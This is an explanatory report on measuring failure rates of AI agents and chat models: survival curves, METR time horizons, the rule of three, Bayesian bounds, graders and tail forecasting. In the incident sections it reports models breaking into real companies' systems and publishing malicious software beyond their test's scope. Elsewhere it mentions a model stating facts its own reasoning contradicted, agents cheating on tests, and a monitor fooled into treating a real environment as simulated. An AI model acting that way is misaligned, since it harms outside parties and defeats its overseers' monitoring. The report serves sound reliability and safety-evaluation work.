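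Even within the sample, the category rates give only a range for the share of responses that fall into at least one category. The 20 live rates for GPT-5.4 sum to 1.4% of responses, which is an upper limit because one response can belong to several categories. The lower limit is 0.3%, the rate of the most common category, fabricated facts. That category includes only statements that the model presented as true after its own chain of thought had indicated otherwise, so it excludes ordinary factual mistakes, which are probably much more common.

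## Which measure suits agents that run for hours or days?

The rates OpenAI published for ChatGPT are mostly per response. An agent may take thousands of steps to finish a task, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result or do damage along the way. In one cybersecurity test that Anthropic investigated in 2026, a Claude model took about 1,880 actions. A developer could state an agent's failure probability per task, per hour or per action. Converting between these is harder than for a chat service, because the risk may change during a run.

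### Failure rates that change during a run

*Survival*, written S(t), is the probability that a run has gone t hours without failing. The failure rate at time t is the chance of failing in the next short interval, given no failure so far, divided by the length of that interval. In terms of the survival curve,

λ(t) = −S′(t)/S(t),

where S′(t) is the slope of the curve. If the rate is constant, S(t) = e^(−λt), and an agent that has worked for ten hours is no more likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started.

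The rate rises if small errors pile up in the agent's code or notes. It falls if most failures come early, for instance because the agent misreads the task at the start and does well whenever it gets past that point. The Weibull curve, a standard formula in survival analysis, covers all of these cases:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1.

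Whether restarting an agent makes it more reliable depends on whether its failure rate rises or falls during a run. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a 16-hour task in one go, and the operator can split the task into 16 one-hour pieces and clear the agent's memory after each. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that all 16 pieces succeed is still 50%. If the rate rises with k = 2, the chance is 96%, because no piece lasts long enough for the rate to climb much. If it falls with k = 0.6, the chance is 12%, because the agent goes through the risky first hour 16 times.

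### Ord's half-life model

Most of the evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, and the 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

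Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for the shape of these curves. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its 50% horizon T₅₀ is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

The failure rate would be constant if long tasks were chains of subtasks and failing any one subtask meant failing the whole task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

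Under the model, an agent succeeds with probability p on tasks of length T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5. This length is 0.32 of the half-life for 80% success and 0.0145 of it for 99%. An agent with a 16-hour half-life would therefore complete 80% of tasks that take a person 5.2 hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of 14 minutes or less, and 99.9% only on tasks of 83 seconds or less.

Ord could only roughly check whether agents fail at a constant rate. METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. That ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise, to the 0.32 that a constant rate would give. Human results fitted less well. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate implies they would complete 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, apparently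 an arithmetic slip.)

### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter k below 1 for every model, which means the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For recent models, k was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and for humans it was about 0.37. Because of these results, Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents' failure rates "systematically decline" during a task.

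The choice of curve hardly matters near the 50% horizon but matters a great deal far from it. METR uses a third formula, the log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T₅₀)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls with length. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the three formulas give:

| Curve | 80% length | 99% length | Chance of completing a 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 25% |
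| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 35% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 33% |

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and the log-logistic curve fitted seven better. Hamilton estimates that telling the two apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because METR would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and a safety case that relied on one would depend on the choice of formula.

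Reading these curves as survival curves also has a more basic problem. METR compares short tasks with long ones rather than recording when an agent fails during a single task, and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for a given agent, and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. The combined failure rate starts at 0.35 per hour and drops below 0.008 per hour by ten hours, because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks and mostly easy ones remain. The rate appears to fall about 45-fold, although it is constant within every task. Ord noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

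METR's results show that tasks of similar length can differ widely in how reliably an agent completes them. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that even a precisely measured log-logistic or Weibull horizon curve can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If the rate within a task is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, whatever that task's rate. The share of one-hour tasks on which both of two runs succeed should then equal the success rate of single runs on two-hour tasks. If the rate rises during a task, a two-hour run is riskier than two one-hour runs, so the share will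 instead equal the single-run success rate at some length below two hours.

When Ruiqi Zhao compared runs from different batches, the five strongest models in METR's older data all showed the pattern of a rising rate. In the newer data, three of the five models with enough such runs showed it. But when the analysis used all pairs of runs and only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strongest models clearly showed it. The main analyses found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model.

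These results assume that runs of the same task are independent and that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. If tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for agents, the same pattern would appear even if the failure rate stayed constant during a run. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work, so it doesn't support Ord's claim that their failure rates fall. To find out, researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths.

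### METR's current horizons

Horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

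On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that draws on The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the achievable length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be 35 minutes with a constant failure rate and about two minutes with a Weibull curve at k = 0.6.

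The human times behind these figures are uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, 31 of the 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, and METR had measured how long people took for only five of those and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time by less than 10%. The choice of statistical method also matters more now that models complete most of the tasks. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, which lowered some of them by up to 20%.

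A time horizon measures how long a task takes a human expert, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent works four times as fast as an expert, it finishes a 16-hour task in four hours, and a constant failure rate of 0.043 per human hour becomes 0.17 per hour of running time.

A time horizon also doesn't measure safety. METR counts a run as a failure if the agent does not solve the task, and most such failures harm nobody. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents broke into a real company's systems, realised they were real and stopped. Stopping was right, but it would count as a failure on a test of ability. Another agent might delete a stranger's files while completing its task, and that run could count as a success on the same test. METR checks runs for cheating and changes their scores, but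 a time horizon still can't replace a rate of dangerous failures.

### Choosing a clock

Human time is only one way to measure an agent's exposure:

| Clock | Most useful for | What can distort the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wall time | Supervision and incident response | Faster chips, or waiting for a program to finish |
| Human time | Comparing tasks of different lengths | Tasks that are hard for people but easy for agents, or the reverse |
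| Tokens | Studying how errors build up in long texts | Longer or shorter reasoning |
| Actions | Finding the steps that go wrong | Splitting one command into several |
| Irreversible actions | Setting permissions and approval checks | Disagreement about what can be undone |

The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but climbs steadily for longer ones. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A failure rate per hour of human task time would average over hours that differ in difficulty.

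To compare the other clocks, take an imagined agent whose runs last five hours and contain 2,000 actions. Ten of the actions in each run are irreversible, such as sending an email or deleting a customer's records, and one run in 100,000 includes a dangerous one. Changes that make no task any safer or riskier can still alter some of the figures:

| Dangerous failures | Original agent | Ten times as fast | Twice as many reversible actions |
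|---|---|---|---|
| Per run | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Per hour of running | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Per action | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Per irreversible action | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

The original agent's hourly rate would be in the SIL 1 band of IEC 61508, but the faster agent's would be too high for any level, though each task is exactly as dangerous as before. (The second change assumes that the extra steps take no extra time.)

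An agent's irreversible actions are the closest equivalent to what safety engineers call a demand. An operator can add a check before each one, such as a person who must approve it or a program that can block it, and measure how often the check lets a dangerous action through. If the check missed 1 dangerous action in 100, the agent in the example would cause harm in 1 run in 10 million.

Irreversible actions can be hard to identify in advance. Reading a page doesn't change it, but if the page contains someone's password, the agent can't unlearn it in the middle of a run. An author can withdraw published software, but it may already be installed on other computers.

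#### Memory, resets and recovery

Counting actions as independent trials would be wrong for most agents, because everything in an agent's memory can influence its next step. Anthropic found that the probability of a harmful action by Claude Mythos 5, the model that took about 1,880 actions, depended heavily on what the model had just been doing. Its researchers replayed the run from points close to harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder, but it stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its memory. It stopped in 55% when it had taken one step between the reminder and the action, and in 40% when it had taken three.

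An agent's software may also shorten its memory during a run by replacing the older part of the record with a summary, which is called a *compaction*. Mythos 5 went through two compactions. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model almost never acknowledged that they might shortly before the second compaction, but did so in about 40% of its answers just afterwards. A compaction can change an agent's behaviour abruptly, so the number of actions since the last compaction may predict failures better than the number since the start of the run.

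Even completely clearing an agent's memory leaves behind the files it has changed, the messages it has sent and the accounts it has opened. Wall time still matters, since an account left open overnight can be misused whether or not the agent remembers it. Repeated runs count as independent trials only if the tester restores the agent's surroundings as well as its memory.

Recovery from errors matters most when interpreting figures per action. An agent with a 1% chance of error on each action would almost never finish a 2,000-action task if it could not repair any errors. If it noticed and fixed 99 errors out of 100, it would finish 82% of the time with the same error rate per action. Irreversible errors cannot be repaired, which is another reason to count irreversible actions separately.

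### Four incidents and two denominators

Anthropic's incidents show how much the choice of denominator matters with real data. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

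Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped.

In its later assessment, in September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic had meanwhile widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The counts give four different rates:

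| Counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 test runs | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 runs | 141,006 test runs | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 7 runs | 481 million transcripts | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

There were more runs than incidents because four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. A probability per run should count runs in both the numerator and the denominator, so for the first search it is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 23,500. But those four runs faced the same test with the same open connection, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated failures.

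The rate per transcript is about 2,600 times lower than the rate per test run if both count incidents. The 481 million transcripts include many tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, records from training, and logs of *subagents*, helper copies that a model starts for part of a job. In many of these, the model had no connection to the outside world and no reason to attack anything. Adding them to the denominator lowers the rate, just as adding harmless messages lowers a content filter's miss rate, so the lower rate does not mean that the models were safer than Anthropic first thought. Transcripts and runs are also different units, because a run that uses subagents can produce several transcripts.

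Even the smaller denominator is too broad for some purposes. Anthropic selected the 141,006 runs because the model could have obtained internet access, and did not report how many runs had it. If 1,000 did, the chance of an attack given an open connection would be 0.6%. The chance might be far higher when the task has no permitted solution. In Anthropic's simulated test of that kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Similar behaviour can therefore have a probability of roughly 80% or about 1 in 100 million, depending on the denominator.

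The useful figure depends on the decision. The 80% figure is the right one for deciding whether to run such a test without checking the network, because it measures what happens once the connection is open. Estimating how many incidents a year of testing will bring requires the rate over all the planned tests, which accounts for how often a connection is left open by mistake. None of the figures applies to ordinary customers, since the models ran without the safeguards that accompany Anthropic's released products and were told to attack.

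#### Why the run lengths are not enough

Anthropic reports that the seven runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. That isn't enough for an hourly rate, because the denominator has to include the hours of all the runs that did no harm. Six harmful runs among 141,006 would mean very different rates for different average lengths:

| Assumed average length of all runs | Harmful runs per hour of running |
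|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 hour | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 hours | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Dividing the seven runs by their own total length would give one failure every 10 to 34 hours, which only restates how long the harmful runs lasted. The average across all runs may be much shorter. A model that finds the hidden text quickly has little time to go onto the internet, while one that can't reach its target may keep trying other routes for a day or more. Long runs would then be partly a sign of trouble rather than a cause of it, and cutting runs short might prevent fewer attacks than one would expect from a constant hourly rate.

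#### Cases that a search misses

The numerator may be wrong as well. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Dividing four incidents by 141,006 would be a mistake because the overlooked transcripts belong in the denominator too, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.

The wider search began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which passed 9.2 million transcripts to a Claude model for review. The model found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It did not read the remaining transcripts, which number about 472 million. If the scan had missed one harmful transcript in every 100 million of these, there would be about five more cases, and the total would more than double.

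Models that review transcripts can also miss incidents. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A published rate of detected incidents is therefore a lower limit on the actual rate unless someone has measured how many incidents the search misses. One way to measure this is to plant known cases among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

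### Cheating in chosen scenarios

Denominators can also be too narrow. Suppose a tester builds 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat, for instance by copying answers from an unprotected file, and the agent cheats in 4% of runs. The tester can use this figure to compare agents, but not as a rate for everyday work, because many real tasks may offer no chance to cheat. If one real task in 1,000 offered a similar chance and the agent cheated on 4% of those, it would cheat on 4 tasks in 100,000.

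An average over scenarios can also hide a concentrated risk. If all 25 scenarios had the same number of runs, cheating in every run of one scenario and in none of the others would also produce an average of 4%. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would face 25 times the average risk, so rates for each scenario are more useful than the average to customers who know what their tasks are like.

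Cheating is also a broad category. An agent that tampers with a test to make its code pass may cause little harm in a practice exercise but a great deal in hospital software. Like a horizon, a cheating rate must be combined with a separate estimate of the resulting harm to measure dangerous failures.

### Per task, per hour or per action?

For most customers, the task is the best unit. They want to know whether the agent will finish the job and whether it will do any damage along the way. These need separate figures, each for tasks of a stated kind and length. A 90% success rate on half-hour tasks is little help in predicting the rate on eight-hour tasks, because researchers have not yet established how success rates change with task length.

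A figure per irreversible action is better for the people who decide what an agent may do. It shows them what they gain by removing a permission or adding an approval check, and it doesn't change when the agent gets faster or writes longer notes. But it can miss harm that builds up through many small steps. An agent could make a company's records useless through hundreds of minor edits, each of which a reviewer would have approved. The developer should also measure harm over whole runs.

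Some agents, such as one that watches a company's servers around the clock, have no natural end to their task. An hourly rate suits them well because they are closer to the continuous functions in IEC 61508 than to a guard that waits for an alarm. But an hourly rate measured in short tests may not hold in long runs. Suppose tests show a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous failure in the first hour. Over 100 hours, a constant rate gives a 0.1% chance. If the rate rises over time, with a Weibull shape parameter of k = 2, the chance is 9.5%. If it falls, with k = 0.6, the chance is 0.016%. A developer who has tested only one-hour runs can't tell which of these applies, and should either test for the full 100 hours or restart the agent and restore its surroundings every hour.

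## What evidence can support a very low failure rate?

One safe 100-hour run is weak evidence about an agent that may fail dangerously in one run in 100,000, because such an agent would nearly always complete a single run safely. The developer has to repeat the run many times.

### The rule of three

If a system fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the other demands, the probability that it completes n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np). This probability is 5% when np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so if p were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n demands would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on p and this shortcut the *rule of three*.

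| Target | Failure-free exposure needed |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁵ per demand | 300,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁹ per demand | 3 billion demands |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years on one machine |

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 correct answers in a row to support 99.9% and 300,000 to support 99.999%. Jones and colleagues report that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries. For an agent whose runs last 100 hours each, 300,000 clean runs would take 30 million hours.

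Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a failure probability above the bound would get through the test without a failure less than 5% of the time. The chance that this particular system meets the target also depends on how plausible that was before the test. Higher confidence takes more evidence. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence, and 11.5 for the 99.999% that Thumm and colleagues chose for their robot system.

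Systems that meet the target often fail this kind of test. A system whose true failure probability is a tenth of the 10⁻⁴ target still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 demands. A tester can plan to allow one failure, but then needs about 47,000 demands to support the same target.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. If human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a self-driving fleet needs to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to support a claim that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a claim about injuries needs fewer miles.

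### Why testing can't reach the lowest hourly rates

The last row of the table is aviation's target for a catastrophic failure. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines whether any available method could show that software meets such targets. It cites a processor for urban trains that was required to have a failure probability below 10⁻¹² per hour. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 342 million years of running without a failure.

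Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an assessor with no prior opinion, the probability that software which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

The software therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. An assessor who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours. The same calculation gives a 95% probability that the hourly failure rate is below 3/t₀, where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours observed, which in this case matches the rule of three.

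A strong prior belief that a system is reliable reduces the testing needed, but most of the confidence then comes from the belief. In one example, an assessor wants to establish an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand hours. The assessor would essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before the test began.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and calculated that the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one machine and 114 years when testing 10,000. They note that fault-tolerant systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten at once.

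Each repair made during the test removes less of the risk than the one before, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system. At the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure. At the 130th, it was 70 times the new, higher estimate. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in another program and estimated that exposing just the last of its 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, so the tester needs another long failure-free run after the last repair.

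Systems that receive few inputs are an exception. If a system gets one input a month and the tester can run each test in a tenth of a second, the average wait in Butler and Finelli's example drops to 16 days. They consider this unrealistic for real-time systems, partly because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one. The tester also has to decide whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

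The standard IEC 61508 leaves this problem unresolved. According to Daniels and Tudor, it highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

Extremely reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. The evidence came from very many copies already in service, and it covered only the period before a large outage on 15 January 1990.

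### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor often knows something before testing starts, such as how carefully the developers worked or whether a proof covers part of the design. But few assessors could turn this knowledge into a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the part of the prior belief that the evidence can justify and assumes the worst about the rest. Zhao lists conservative inference from incomplete prior knowledge among existing software reliability methods.

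Suppose an assessor gives a probability θ that a system is perfect, with a pfd of zero. The target is a pfd of at most b. The least favourable assumption puts all the remaining probability, 1 − θ, just above b, since such a system misses the target but is the hardest to expose by testing. After n failure-free demands, the probability that the system meets the target is then at least

θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

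For a target of 10⁻⁴ and a final probability of 95%, the required number of demands depends on θ as follows:

| Prior probability of perfection | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,000 |
| 50% | 29,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% or more | none |

With a 50% prior probability of perfection, the method requires about as many tests as the rule of three. Its advantage is greater for predictions over a long future. If a system has a 90% prior probability of perfection and has handled n demands without failure, the chance that it will handle the next 10n without failure is at least 92.7%, even in the worst case for the remaining 10%. The assessor with no prior opinion would put that chance at only 9%.

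The method is conservative about everything except θ, and an error in θ directly affects the result. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation for development methods shows how hard θ is to justify. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects and the assessor starts with no opinion, its probability of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore requires eight successes in eight past projects, all similar enough to count. Success here would mean producing a perfect program, which nobody can confirm by watching it run for a few years. A mathematical proof could support a higher θ, but proofs can contain errors and apply only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings.

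For a language model, an assessor could replace perfection with a very small failure probability, ε. Each θ in the formula is then multiplied by (1 − ε)ⁿ. With θ = 50% and ε a tenth of the target, the number of demands rises from 29,000 to about 33,000, so the method works without assuming perfection. The assessor still needs a reason to believe the failure probability is as low as ε, and developers have little experience to support that belief when each new model differs from the last.

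### When the grader becomes the limit

A large chat service gathers exposure much faster than a reactor or an aircraft. The service in the running example handles 2.5 billion messages a day, so it reaches 3 billion in 1.2 days. If none of those messages failed, the operator could support a bound of 10⁻⁹ per message.

This speed helps only with targets set per message. A target of 10⁻⁹ per service hour would allow a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁷ per message, and the operator would again need 342,000 years to support it. Supporting a target of 10⁻⁹ per instance hour would take 125 days with a million copies.

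The operator also has to notice the failures. At a true rate of 10⁻⁹ per message, the service has an average of 2.5 failures a day. A grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless message in 10,000 raises 250,000 false alarms a day, so at most one flagged message in 100,000 is a real failure. At one minute per flagged message, checking them all would take about 4,200 hours a day, which would require more than 500 reviewers working full days.

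Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't solve the problem. Even if the operator knew the false-alarm rate exactly and the errors were independent, the daily number of false alarms would vary by about 500 in either direction, 200 times the daily number of real failures. It would take over 400 years for the total number of real failures to exceed twice the random variation in the total number of false alarms. To show that a grader's false-alarm rate is below 10⁻⁹, the operator would need 3 billion messages already known to be harmless.

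The same grader would be good enough for common failures. OpenAI's figure for harassment by GPT-5.4 was 63.4 per 100,000 responses, and the grader's false alarms would add about 10 to that.

For rare failures, it is more practical to use several graders in turn. The first can raise many false alarms as long as it misses few failures. A slower, stricter model then rechecks whatever the first flags, and people read what remains. If the second grader cleared 99.9% of the false alarms, people would have about 250 harmless messages to read each day along with the real failures. It might clear fewer, because messages the first grader misjudges are likely to be hard for the second too.

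Failures that the graders miss are harder to deal with because nobody sees them. If the graders catch only half of all failures, a clean record supports an upper bound on the failure rate twice as high as it would if they caught every one. If an operator plants 300 known failures among the messages and the graders find them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate, but only for failures like the planted ones.

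Using several model judges doesn't remove errors they share. Zhao notes that judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position or answers that resemble their own, and that agreement between them can't reveal a common bias. An assessor needs cases that experts have checked independently.

### Dependent samples

The rule of three counts independent demands. When failures cluster within conversations, the tester has to replace n with the *effective sample size*, which comes from the formula for clustered samples:

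n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of messages in each conversation and ρ is the correlation between their results. With five messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, 3 billion messages count as about 1.4 billion. Even if all the messages in a conversation failed together or not at all, they would still count as 600 million, and the bound would be 5 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁹.

Causes that affect the whole service at once reduce the evidence far more. Suppose a fault causes failures only under a server condition that occurs on 1 day in 100. A clean record over 1.2 days then provides almost no evidence about the fault, however many messages it contains, because the condition probably didn't occur. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of days. If the days are independent, it would take about 300 clean days to support the claim that such a fault affects fewer than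 1 day in 100.

Simulations can also run a very large number of trials from a small amount of independent evidence. Thumm and colleagues placed a simulated person around a robot 265 billion times, but they started from limited recordings of human movement. More placements make the estimate more precise for the recorded movements but add no evidence about other movements. Thumm and colleagues state that their bound holds under their test distribution.

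### When old evidence goes stale

A bound applies only to the version of the service that produced the evidence. Zhao cites Chen and colleagues, who found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. If an operator changes something important every 30 days, each version in the running example handles 75 billion messages. A record with no failures could then support a bound of 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per message at best, and only when the operator is about to replace the version.

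Engineers in other fields often make small changes to a design, test the changed parts, and rely on earlier evidence for the rest. Littlewood and Strigini find this harder to justify for software because there is no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. A model trained for a few more weeks might behave almost identically on most prompts but very differently on a few, and those few could account for most of the risk.

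Evidence from live use also comes only after users have been exposed to the risk. If the true failure rate were 10⁻⁶, the 1.2 days of testing would produce about 3,000 failures. An operator can reduce that number by first releasing the model to 1% of users. One day with 25 million messages and no failures supports an upper bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the failure rate. At that rate, a full release could still cause 300 failures a day, so the operator would need to expand the release in several steps.

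Before a release, developers have much smaller samples. Replaying 200,000 past conversations without finding a failure supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Developers have to extrapolate to make claims about rarer failures.

### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

A test query that produces a harmless answer may still have come close to producing a harmful one. The method of Jones and colleagues therefore starts with each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It then uses these probabilities to estimate the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability of any query in a much larger deployment.

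The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities and rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score there, −(ln n + b)/a, converts back into the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

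The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the highest values follow a simple pattern even when the rest of the distribution is complicated. Under this pattern, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor.

In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast continues at that pace:

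| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably see no failures, but the forecast is that some query would fail one time in 15.

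Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad answer across all n queries. They draw n elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary queries and the fitted line for the rarest ones, then combine them using the earlier formula for queries of unequal risk.

#### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a rival method, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

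| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, up to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Aggregate risk, up to 500,000 queries, from 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, from 1,000 | 0.76 | 4.04 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were closer than that, with 72% of the worst-query forecasts within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal curve did so in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

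The researchers tested aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000. The larger deployments therefore contained no new kinds of query, and the researchers note that this slightly understates the true risk.

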